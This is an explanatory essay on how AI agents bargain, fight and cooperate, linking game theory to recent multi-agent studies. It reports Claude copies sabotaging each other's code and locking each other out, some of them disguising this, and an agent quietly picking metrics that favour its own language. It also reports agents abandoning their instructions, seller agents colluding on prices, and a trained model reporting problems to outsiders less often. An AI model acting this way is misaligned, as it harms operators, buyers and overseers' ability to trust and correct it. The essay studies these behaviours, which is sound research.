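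Suppose agents A and B want the same 100 hours of machine time, and each could try to lock the other out. Each has a 50% chance of winning all the hours and would use up work worth 20 hours in the attempt. A fight is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 hours to each on average. Both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than 30 hours, such as 31 and 69 or 50 and 50. In general, if A wins with probability *p*, and A's and B's losses from fighting are *a* and *b* as shares of the prize, both prefer any deal that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. This range is *a* + *b* wide, so a more damaging fight leaves more room for a deal. The result holds if the agents don't enjoy gambling and can divide the prize.

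Agents can fail to reach a deal because they know different things. If each is certain that it would win, each expects 80 hours from a fight, and no split of 100 hours can satisfy both. With these costs, no split works once both agents put their own chances of winning above 70%. They could correct this mistake by comparing what they know, but each has a reason to overstate its strength to get a better deal, or to hide it to keep an advantage in a fight. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan knew more about both armies, but it couldn't convince Russia just by claiming to be strong, and explaining its plans might have spoiled them.

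An agent may even choose to risk a fight when it knows its chances exactly. Suppose A doesn't know how many hours B would use up in a fight. The number is 40 with a probability of 60%, and 10 otherwise. B would accept as little as 10 hours in the first case, but no less than 40 in the second. If A demands 60 hours, B always accepts. If A demands 90, B accepts 60% of the time, and otherwise they fight and A can expect 30. A can therefore expect 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 30 = 66 hours from the larger demand, so it makes that demand and accepts a 40% chance of a fight. B can't prevent this by saying that it would use up few hours in a fight, since it would say the same if it would use up many.

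A deal may also be worthless without someone to enforce it. Suppose the agent that strikes first wins 80% of the time. Each can then expect 80 − 20 = 60 hours from a surprise attack, so each needs at least 60 hours to prefer peace, but there are only 100 to divide. Both would still do better with an even split than with a fight in which they attack at the same moment, but neither can trust the other to keep to it. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers without a sheriff. Repeated meetings don't help here, because the loser can't retaliate later.

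A promise can also fail because power is about to shift. Suppose A and B have 100 hours to share today and another 100 tomorrow. A fight would lose each agent 20 hours, and the winner of a fight today would get all 200. B has a 70% chance of winning today, so it can expect 120 hours from fighting, while A can expect 40. Tomorrow A will get administrator rights, and B's chance of winning will fall to 10%. B would then expect to lose more than it gained by fighting, so A could take all of tomorrow's 100 hours. If B keeps the peace today, the most it can get is today's 100, so it fights. Both agents would prefer a deal that gave B 65 hours each day, since B would get 130 in total and A would get 70. But A would have no reason to keep its promise once it had administrator rights.

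Fearon gives less weight to prizes that rivals can't divide, because they can usually take turns, draw lots or compensate the loser in some other way. Mafia bosses, for example, have reportedly used lotteries to share out building contracts among their families.

States have no higher authority to enforce their deals, but agents on a company's machine usually do. An operator can limit how many jobs each account runs, or deny administrator rights to every agent. This removes the advantage of striking first, and the agents no longer have to trust each other's promises to share. It works only if the operator knows the agents are in conflict.

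### Three agents and one codebase

Anthropic also tested how agents behave when their instructions conflict and no operator steps in. In each episode, three copies of one Claude model worked on separate machines. Each had to rewrite the same Python program, stored on a fourth machine, in a different language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours for each model. It had seen similar behaviour in real use.

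All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They used increasingly aggressive methods to sabotage each other's work and protect their own, and in some cases disguised what they were doing. One copy of Mythos Preview considered locking the others out. It weighed the fact that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues" against an endless fight that would leave the program unusable. Its reasoning shows no wish to harm the others, but it had a motive to strike first, as in Fearon's example, because whichever agent locks the others out first wins.

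Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. Some ended by force, when one agent shut the others out. Some ended in passivity, when all but one gave up. Others ended in a truce, when all three agreed on a solution. The rest never settled. With Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's newest models at the time, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled.

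The agents that made peace understood that the others were following different instructions and were not hostile. In many of these runs they apologised in notes attached to the code, removed the harmful programs they had written, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. The conflict had started from a lack of information, as Fearon's theory allows, but this information was easy to share because an agent has little reason to lie about which language it was told to use. The older models mostly failed at a problem that honest communication could have largely solved, and Anthropic attributes their escalation to a recurring inability to consider the goals of others.

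Anthropic concludes that a model's tendency to cooperate is unrelated to its other capabilities, but the outcomes of the runs don't fit this well. Mythos 5 almost always reached a truce, while the two older, less capable models seldom did. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and both Mythos models also settled within two hours, but dozens of runs with the older models never settled.

Anthropic's claim fits better with what happened before the truces. The Mythos models often locked the others out and only then looked for a peaceful solution, in some runs undoing the lockouts. In a count of final outcomes, such a run looks the same as one in which nobody used force. That matters little if the damage is a blocked account that someone can restore, but it would matter a great deal if the agents had deleted data or interrupted a service people relied on. A more capable agent can do such things faster.

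The experiment gives some evidence that newer models are better at ending a conflict, but little evidence that they are less likely to start one. It can't show that greater capability caused the improvement, because newer models also differ in how Anthropic trained them. The three agents in each run were copies of the same Claude model, which may have made it easier for one to guess why another was in its way. Agents from different companies might take longer to reach a truce.

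In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents settled the matter with a contest. Each prepared a version of the program in its own language, and the best-performing version would stay. Like a lottery, a contest can settle who gets a prize that can't be divided, but the agent that proposes the test can influence the odds. In one case, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost and gave up the codebase, although nothing forced them to keep their word. They cooperated well with each other, but in doing so abandoned their original instructions under a rule that no person had chosen.

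## Repeated dealings, reputation and rules

The three agents that fought over one codebase had a single conflict to settle, but agents that share a test machine may meet every hour. An agent that overloads the machine now has to share it with the same agents later. Even if each agent would gain by defecting in a single meeting, later meetings can give it a reason to cooperate. A reputation that follows it to new partners can also do this, as can a rule that changes the consequences of defecting.

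### When the future outweighs the temptation

Suppose agents A and B repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma over the test machine. In game theorists' notation, an agent's payoff in each round is T (temptation) = 5 if it floods while the other holds back, R (reward) = 3 if both hold back, P (punishment) = 1 if both flood, and S (the "sucker's payoff") = 0 if it holds back while the other floods. After each round, they play another with probability δ.

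B follows a simple rule. It holds back until A floods once, and from then on it always floods. If A always holds back, it gets R now, R in the second round with probability δ, R in the third with probability δ², and so on. The total is

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

If A floods now, it gets T once and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ) in total. Holding back is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

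With these payoffs, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. If the chance of another round is 0.8, A can expect 15 from holding back and 9 from flooding. If it is 0.3, A can expect 4.3 from holding back and 5.4 from flooding, so it floods.

Under B's rule, a single flood by mistake ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move, is more forgiving. But it also makes cheating more attractive, because A can flood once, accept one round of punishment and return to cooperation. A then gets 5 + 0 over the two rounds, compared with 3 + 3δ for holding back in both, so holding back is at least as good only if the chance of another round is at least 2/3.

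Cooperation is harder to sustain if the agents know which round is the last, as agents with a common deadline do. If two agents know they will share the machine for exactly ten rounds, both flood it in round ten because there are no later rounds to affect. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to hold back in round nine either. The same reasoning applies to round eight and every round before it. Real players often cooperate for a while anyway, because the argument requires each to be sure that the other will follow it to the end.

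Repetition with no known last round makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If B always floods, A can do no better than flood too, so permanent defection is also an equilibrium. In one repeated prisoner's dilemma run by Anthropic, the agents all defected at the same time even though they could talk to each other.

### Reputation among strangers

An agent may never meet the same partner twice, but its next partner may know how it treated the last one. The biologist Martin Nowak (2006) gave a condition for when this is enough to sustain helping:

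q > c/b

Here *q* is the probability of knowing a partner's reputation, *c* is what the helper gives up and *b* is what the partner gains. To see why, suppose everyone helps except when they know that the partner refuses to help others. An agent that helps gains *b* − *c* overall. An agent that never helps gives up nothing, but gets help only from partners who don't know its reputation, which is worth (1 − *q*)*b* on average. Helping is better when *b* − *c* is more than (1 − *q*)*b*, which simplifies to Nowak's condition. If an agent gives up 5 to help and the partner gains 20, partners need to know each other's reputation more than a quarter of the time.

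For AI agents, *q* may be close to zero. An agent that can start again under a new name loses its bad record, and one that stops running when its task ends has no later dealings for its reputation to affect. Anthropic writes that agents enter a market "with no reputation to lose".

A record can also mislead. If A refuses to help a known free-rider, an observer who sees only the refusal may think A is a free-rider too. To judge A fairly, the observer has to know what A's partner had done before, and perhaps what that partner's partners had done.

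### Sanctions, contracts and mediators

Sanctions let agents pay to punish defectors or reward cooperators. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested sanctions in a public goods game, the standard model of free-riding. Each of seven agents gets 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide it equally among the agents. An agent gets back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of each token it contributes, so it does best by contributing nothing. But if all seven contribute everything, each ends up with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes.

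In each round, agents could choose to join a group with sanctions. Members received another 20 tokens, and could spend one to take three from another member or to give another member one. An agent that contributes nothing saves about 15.4 tokens. If the other six members each spend one token to punish it, it loses 18, so free-riding leaves it worse off. However, each punisher would be better off leaving the punishment to the others, which creates a second dilemma over who enforces the rule.

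A binding contract changes the payoffs directly. Suppose the agents on the test machine agree that if one floods while the other holds back, the one that floods must pay the other 3.

| | B: hold back | B: flood |
|---|---|---|
| **A: hold back** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **A: flood** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Holding back is now better whatever the other agent does. The contract needs something the agents can transfer and someone to enforce the payment.

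A mediator is a third party that the agents can allow to act for them. It announces in advance that it will hold back for both agents if both delegate to it, and flood on behalf of the delegating agent if only one does. If its partner delegates, an agent gets 3 by delegating too, and at most 1 otherwise. If its partner doesn't delegate, the agent loses nothing by delegating, since the mediator floods for it. The agents have to trust the mediator but not each other.

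*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that contracts and mediators can each make full cooperation an equilibrium in any such dilemma. Repetition and detailed reputations can each do the same if the chance of another round is high enough. But universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four, so theory alone can't predict which outcome a group of language models will reach.

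### Which rules worked for language models

Tewolde and colleagues therefore tested all four in the same games. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and told each model to maximise its own points. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other.

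In the repeated games, the chance of another round was 80%, and models saw the last three rounds. For contracts and mediators, the models proposed the terms themselves and voted on them. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved on average, where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which models that earned more replaced the others over 1,000 steps.

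| Rule | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including partners' partners | 23% | not tested |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | not tested |
| Repetition with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Without any added rule, all the newer models defected almost every time. Only GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most games. The ranking of the rules is less certain than it looks in the table, because each combination of models ran only three times and the margins of error for repetition and mediation overlap.

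Reputation did badly because the models did not use it as Nowak's condition requires. Their behavior partly fit the condition, since they defected in 80–100% of cases against partners that had defected in the last round. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet, so a good reputation brought no reward. Longer records made this worse.

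With the rules in place, models that cooperated earned more and spread under selection. Without the rules, selection drove out the more cooperative models and lowered everyone's payoff.

### When the group is large

These games had two or three players, but Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested groups of up to 256 in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. To make this practical, they had each model describe a strategy in words and then write it as a short program, which played the game. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 9,216 strategies, half under instructions to be selfish and half under instructions to serve the group. The programs played three games for 20 rounds each: a public goods game, a game with a shared resource that shrinks if players take too much, and a game in which at least half the players must contribute to prevent a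 disaster. The programs received only the number of players who had cooperated in the previous round.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tend to copy the model and type of instruction used by higher earners. The table shows the groups' total results after 2,000 generations, on a scale from the worst possible (0%) to the best possible (100%).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
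|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

In groups of 64, more than 80% of users ended up with selfish agents in every game. One reason is that contributors get less back in larger groups. In the public goods game, a contribution of 1 returns 2/*n* to the contributor in a group of *n*, which is 0.5 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Reciprocity also works less well in large groups, because an agent that stops cooperating to punish a free-rider harms everyone else too, and when players see only a total, they can't tell who defected first. When groups are small, some happen to consist only of cooperators, and these do so well that others copy them.

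Willis and colleagues present these results as a sign of risk rather than a prediction. Their agents couldn't talk, revise their strategies or identify each other, and real users don't switch models after every disappointing result.

### Paying a fair share out of habit

Models also contribute when contributing makes no sense. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran 3,950 games with five models that companies might deploy in large numbers. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool holds less than 120 units at the end, everyone loses their remaining units with probability *p*.

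If everyone pays a fair share of 20, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − *p*, or 40(1 − *p*) on average. The group should therefore pay nothing when the risk *p* is below one half and exactly 120 when *p* is above one half. Human groups in the original game reached the target in half their games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%.

Four of the models contributed close to 20 units per player at every risk level above zero. The fifth, Grok 4.20, contributed far more than the target required. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk at all, where a contribution harms the player and helps nobody.

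| Model | Paid at zero risk | Paid at zero risk when told that only its own payoff matters | Games that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 100% |

The models may have contributed because the usual prompt included the statement that the group "must" reach the target and didn't specify what the players should aim for. But a more neutral wording made little difference at zero risk. Most models stopped contributing only when Huynh and colleagues also told them that nothing but their own payoff mattered. Several models could also identify which strategy had the higher payoff at a given risk, but then contributed the same amount as before.

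Qwen3-235B almost never reached the target because nearly all its players contributed 2 for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. At high risk, a player loses more by missing the target than it saves by skipping a payment, so theory doesn't justify this behavior, even though it resembles the last-round problem. The model skipped the last payment just as often when the group needed it as when it didn't. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite never missed the target when it played with copies of itself, but a group in which everyone pays exactly the minimum can't make up for a partner who pays less, and with one Qwen player in the group, it succeeded in only 11 of 30 games.

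Huynh and colleagues conclude that a model's success with copies of itself is weak evidence that it responds to incentives, because a model that always contributes a fixed share looks the same in that test as one that adjusts its share to the stakes.

### Governing a shared lake

In other experiments, agents could talk about a shared resource and later make rules for it. Most build on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In its best-known version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. The group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, but if fewer than 5 tons remain, the population does not recover.

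Most of the 15 models tested emptied the lake or other shared resource within a month or two. With GPT-4o, the best model, the resource survived a full year in 53% of runs. Groups that could communicate overused the resource 21% less than groups that could not. Prompting the agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way also helped. After four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle on a norm, a newcomer with purely selfish instructions joined them, and the survival rate fell to 33%. In some of these runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

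Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, added elections. Each cycle, candidates with assigned characters ranging from altruistic to competitive proposed policies, and the group voted. The winner opened the discussion but couldn't force anyone to obey. With GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders caught 55% more in total than groups without leaders, and the resource lasted more than twice as long.

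It isn't clear how much of this came from the elections. The leaderless groups consisted only of agents without an assigned character. In the other groups, up to half the agents had one, and the altruists among them took little for themselves. With GPT-4o, the total catch was 221 under a permanent leader who cared about the group, 179 under elected leaders and 101 under a permanent competitive leader. Elections may mainly protect a group from being stuck with a bad leader, and voters consistently preferred candidates who put the group first.

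In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents write binding laws. Five agents each needed 7 units of fish per round to stay in the game. They could propose laws as short programs that set catch limits, moved savings or expelled members, and a law took effect if a majority voted for it. Rehm ran each condition 40 times, with eight models from four companies.

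When the lake could feed everyone, laws the agents made themselves raised the share of groups that lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving from 52.5% to 75%. This difference could still be chance, as it is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. When the lake could eventually feed only four of the five agents, laws barely helped, with 2.5% of groups succeeding compared with none. Agents often proposed laws to expel a member, but voted them down. In a controlled test, the same expulsion law passed 8% of the time when the ballot named the member who would have to leave at once, and 55% of the time when the removal would only happen later. A common fund of 100 units worked much better than a law alone, raising success to 27.5%, and all five members stayed in ten of the eleven successful runs.

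### Do reasoning models free-ride more?

*Corrupted by Reasoning* found that models trained to reason at length before answering cooperate less. In its public goods game, OpenAI's o1-mini contributed a quarter of its tokens or less in 69% of its decisions, and o1-preview did so in 51%. The four ordinary models never contributed so little. Llama 3.3 contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, about as much as people in a similar experiment. The ordinary models also kept cooperation going almost entirely with rewards, while people punished more than they rewarded.

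Even these results don't show a simple effect of reasoning. OpenAI's o3-mini free-rode in 7% of decisions at its low reasoning setting, none at medium and 30% at high. The o1 models also differ from Llama in many ways besides reasoning, so Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could not isolate its effect.

Newer evidence doesn't support the claim as a general rule. The cleanest test compares the same model with reasoning on and off, as Tewolde and colleagues did with Gemini 3 Flash. It defected in the plain games either way. Under the added rules, the two versions earned similar amounts. When a mediator was available, for example, the model earned 87% of the possible gain with reasoning and 85% without it. In the harshest version of the simulated lake, Rehm found that extended reasoning helped the group avoid starvation, raising success from 2.5% to 27.5% of runs, though all eleven successes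 involved removing members.

This is only partly reassuring, because the gap seems to have closed through ordinary models becoming less cooperative. In 2025 they cooperated, but in the later tests the newer models defected with or without reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that developers now train all models on examples of reasoning. The instructions may matter just as much, since Tewolde and colleagues told their models to maximise their own points, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues left the goal open.

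### What short games can show about agents at work

Agents in these games are given a list of payoffs before they pick a move, but an agent that repairs software is not. It has to notice that others use the same machine, work out that its requests slow them down and decide whether its instructions give it any reason to care. A model may defect in a game because it was prompted to collect points, and share freely at work because it wasn't told to keep score. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents helped others with nothing to gain in return, which neither reciprocity nor any of these rules would explain.

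The famous games also appear in models' training data. Models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect that this is partly because it is so common in that data. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem with scenarios told in ordinary language, such as haggling over a price or organising workers for a strike. Contestants designed agents without knowing the final scenarios or partners, so each agent had to work out what cooperation meant there, which takes much more skill than choosing "cooperate" from a list. The 2024 agents had some success in negotiation but did badly when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm.

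Short games are better at showing the effect of a single change. With the same models and instructions, adding a contract raised the gain from cooperation from 7% to 80%. That is good evidence that these models respond to enforceable terms when they understand them, but an operator can't use it to predict how often agents will flood a real machine.

### Sellers that stop competing

The conditions that sustain cooperation work just as well when the cooperation harms outsiders. In August 2026, Anthropic described experiments in which three to eight agents sold goods in a simulated market. All paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version of this game, buyers go to the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut each other until the price is close to cost.

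Repetition can prevent this, and the same formula applies. Suppose *n* sellers who all keep to a high price earn M per round in total, or M/*n* each. A seller that slightly undercuts the others takes nearly all of M once, then earns nothing in the price war that follows. With T = M, R = M/*n* and P = 0, keeping the price high is worthwhile when δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. The chance of another round has to be at least 67% with three sellers and 87.5% with eight, so collusion should be harder in larger groups.

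When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one pointed out that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Nothing bound them to the agreement, but each could see the others' prices and respond in the next round.

Anthropic then removed every direct channel, and the agents used a public list of offers to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic regards this as collusion too. Equal prices alone don't prove collusion, since sellers that compete fiercely also end up at the same price, just above cost. Anthropic doesn't say how far above cost these prices were, how many times it ran the experiment or how much buyers lost. The German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms did raise their margins, and they needed no private channel either.

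If the sellers could keep prices high by watching a public list, banning private messages between them would not protect buyers. Hiding the list from sellers would be difficult, because buyers need it to find the cheapest offer.

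## Agents that share a model and a training

Training can change how willing an agent is to cooperate, while contracts and reputations change what it gains by cooperating. A developer can train models in teams and reward them for the team's results, which may make them helpful even where no rule requires it. If a developer runs many copies of one model, each copy may also cooperate because it predicts that the others will reason as it does.

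### What a team reward teaches

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. When several agents act in the same environment, the developer has to decide whose results count towards each agent's reward.

Suppose agents A and B each have a program to repair, and A has worked out how a badly documented library they both use behaves. A can spend its last hour on its own repair, which raises its chance of passing by 10 percentage points, or on writing up the finding for B, which raises B's chance by 30 points. If A's reward is 1 for its own pass and 0 for B's, attempts in which it keeps working score 0.1 higher on average, so training makes A less likely to write to B. If each agent's reward is the total number of passes, attempts in which A writes to B score 0.2 higher on average,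 so training makes A more likely to write, even if B never helps A in return.

Changing only the rewards can lead competing agents to cooperate. *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes experiments with the video game Pong that varied only the players' rewards when the ball went out of play. In the classic version, the player who gets the ball past the other gains a point and the other loses one. If both lost a point instead, each would do best by keeping the ball in play.

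Developers can also mix the two kinds of reward. OpenAI did this with five agents that played the team video game Dota 2, as *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains. If ρ is the reward for an agent's own actions and ρ̄ is the team's average, the agent receives

*r* = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

OpenAI called τ "team spirit". When τ is 0, each agent is rewarded only for its own actions, and when it is 1, all five receive the same reward. The formula also gives an agent's stake in its teammates, in the sense of Roberts's condition. An agent's reward rises by (1 − τ) + τ/5 when it gains 1 and by τ/5 when a teammate gains 1. The stake is the second amount divided by the first, or τ/(5 − 4τ), which is about 17% when τ is 0.5 and 44% when τ is 0.8. An agent therefore needs a reward close to a pure team reward before it values a teammate's gain nearly as much as its own.

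Training for individual results doesn't always discourage helping. If an agent trains alone, it never has a chance to help other agents, so its reward neither encourages nor discourages helping. Its behaviour towards them then depends on what it learned elsewhere, for example from human writing. An agent that meets the same agents repeatedly during training may learn to help them because they help it in return.

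### Which agent earned the reward?

A team reward rises and falls for many reasons unrelated to what A did. Suppose every agent on a team of *N* has an even chance of passing, independently of the others. The total then typically varies by about √*N*/2 from one attempt to the next, which is 0.7 for two agents and 5 for 100. A's message to B still adds only 0.2. The number of attempts needed to detect the message's effect grows with the square of this variation, so a team of 100 needs about 50 times as many attempts as a team of two. Working out which actions earned the reward is called credit assignment.

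Poor credit assignment can reward the wrong behaviour. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) points out that when two agents share the final reward, one that contributes little or does harm gets the same training signal as its partner.

A shared reward can teach an agent to do nothing. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two football players whose reward is the number of goals their team scores. If one becomes a better scorer, the other's shots lower the team's result on average, so the weaker player learns not to shoot and never gets the practice it needs. This looks like free-riding, although neither player gains at the other's expense. Sunehag and colleagues reduced the problem by training a network to divide the team's expected reward into a part for each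 agent, based on what that agent could observe.

Another solution is the difference reward, which *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines as the team's reward minus what the team would have received without the agent:

*D* = *G*(with the agent) − *G*(without the agent)

If A's message did not affect the other 98 agents' results, those results appear in both terms and cancel out. But the difference reward does not divide credit fairly. If A and C send B the same finding, both earn zero, since either message would have been enough. If a tool needs all ten of its builders, each builder earns its full value.

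Training usually can't show what would have happened without a given agent, so many methods estimate it. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) introduced COMA, which trains a second network, the critic, to predict the team's result for each action an agent could have taken while the others' actions stay the same. COMA significantly outperformed similar methods in the strategy game StarCraft.

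*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) checked such estimates against the truth. Eight agents, representing ground crews, bulldozers and aircraft, fought a simulated fire. The simulator could return to any moment and replay it without one agent's action, while keeping chance events, such as the random spread of the fire, the same. The burn score, which measures how much of the map burned and for how long, was 26.6% with a shared reward and 20.9% with difference rewards from the replays. Difference rewards did better in all eight pairs of training runs.

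Training agents with credit from a COMA-style critic worked no better than training them with the shared reward. The critics predicted the team's overall result well, but their estimates of credit for single actions were 9 to 42 times too large. Chance affected the fire far more than any one agent did, so a critic's prediction of the total could be accurate even when its estimate of one agent's small effect was wrong. This is only one simulated task, but it shows that a developer can't confirm the credit is right just by checking how well the critic predicts the team's score.

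Teams of language models have the same problem. Yao, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *LangMARL* that these agents struggle to learn coordination because the overall outcome makes it hard to tell what each agent should change. Their method gives each agent feedback in words on its own contribution.

### Training language models as a team

Developers of language models have handled this problem differently. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) report in *Avalon-M1* that the developers of Kimi K2.5 trained only the agent that plans and distributes the work and kept its helpers fixed, because they found credit assignment too ambiguous and training unstable. The developers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash added a bonus for collaboration to the team's reward.

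Zarov and colleagues gave every agent the same credit, which is the simplest option. One model with 120 billion parameters played a chief executive and up to eight specialists, who shared files and a message board. Training covered 147 kinds of task, and each team earned whatever reward it had collected by a deadline. The deadline gave the agents a reason to divide the work. After training, the average score on 16 other tests, counting both teams and single agents, rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. Teams of up to nine therefore did not need precise credit for each agent, though Zarov and colleagues needed large batches of attempts and don't know if the method would work for hundreds of agents.

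The share of team runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate also rose, from 10% early in training to about 60% near the end. In one task about betting on American football, a specialist saw that the shared workspace had no prediction model yet, asked the teammate who was building it how it was going, and offered to help. These figures count plans and offers whether or not the help made a difference. Zarov and colleagues also didn't train a comparison model on individual rewards, so the increase may partly come from practice with the message board.

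They then tested versions of the model from different stages of training in games where each player had its own payoff.

| Behaviour | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Chose stag in a stag hunt | 98% | 56% |
| Contribution to a public good, no punishment | 49% | 51% |
| Contribution to a public good, with punishment | 94–97% | 94–97% |
| Tokens spent to harm a rival team | 56% | 10–12% |

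The second row doesn't show that contributions rose to 81% halfway through training, then fell to 31% before partly recovering. In the two-team game, the agents mostly kept the tokens they no longer used to harm their rivals, or gave them to their own team. They never put more than 1% into a pool that benefited everyone.

The stag hunt had eight players, all copies of a model trained in teams with itself. Choosing stag was rewarded only if at least six players chose it. Late in training, nearly all the agents mentioned that hare was safe, but they didn't mention self-interest more often than before. In one game, four of the eight chose stag in the first round, and some agents then reasoned that it was too risky to try again.

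A team reward may fail to teach trust because agents who all receive the same reward have no reason to let each other down, so they don't need trust during training. Zarov and colleagues conclude that the model kept cooperating where enforcement or an immediate payoff supported cooperation, but cooperated less where it had to rely on trust. The model also became less likely to report problems to people outside the team in two of three safety tests, although it still refused harmful actions.

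### When trained partners meet strangers

Agents that train together can come to rely on habits that only they share. In the coordination game from the first section, one pair of agents might learn to use seconds and another pair milliseconds. Both pairs get the highest possible score, so their training reveals no problem. But if an operator puts one agent from each pair together, the program breaks.

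Real teamwork involves many such habits, including who starts, who checks the work and what silence means. If two teams independently settle ten of these questions, each with two equally good answers, the chance that they agree on all ten is 1 in 1,024. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues found this kind of failure in the cooking game Overcooked, where agents trained with copies of themselves did much worse with human partners.

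Language models have an advantage here because they can ask a stranger which unit it uses, but they may not ask. They may also differ in how much they contribute. In the shared-target game described earlier, Gemini always succeeded with copies of itself but usually failed when one of the players was Qwen.

Zarov and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which language models that trained together collaborated better than models that trained separately. This could mean that joint training teaches general skills, such as keeping partners informed, or only that the models got used to each other. Researchers would have to test the trained models with unfamiliar partners to find out. Developers can vary the partners during training so that an agent can't rely on one partner's habits.

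### Copies and kin

Copies of one model, like any other agents, can share a goal or have parallel goals. If each copy's goal is its own success, the copies can be rivals however similar they are. Three copies of Claude, for example, came into conflict over one codebase.

Biology seems to offer a reason why copies should help each other anyway. Hamilton's rule, *rb* > *c*, describes when a gene for helping relatives spreads. Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number the relative gains, and *r* is their relatedness. The gene loses copies through the helper but gains copies through the relative, who may carry it too. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, so a gene for helping siblings spreads when the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. For identical twins, *r* is 1, so the gene spreads whenever *b* is greater than *c*. Two copies of a model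 share all their weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so one might set *r* to 1 for them as well.

But training doesn't spread helpfulness the way reproduction does. If an identical twin has more children because its sibling helped it, those children can inherit the tendency to help, even if their parent never helped anyone. Suppose agent A helps its copy, B, and each is rewarded only for its own success. B's higher reward reinforces what B did, such as reading A's message, but not A's decision to help, and A's own reward is lower because of the time it lost. Individual rewards can therefore train copies not to help each other, even though they are as closely "related" as possible.

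When the whole team is rewarded, B's pass also reinforces A's help. Zarov and colleagues compare their model's shared weights to a gene pool, since training strengthens the roles that succeed. The comparison fits their setup because they reward the whole team.

Relatedness in Hamilton's rule also means similarity compared with the average member of the population. If every agent in a population is a copy of the same model, a more helpful version can't spread by replacing others, because there is only one version. The comparison with kin works better when companies choose between different models. If they keep models whose copies work well together and drop the others, helpful models can spread much as helpful genes do.

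### A prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy

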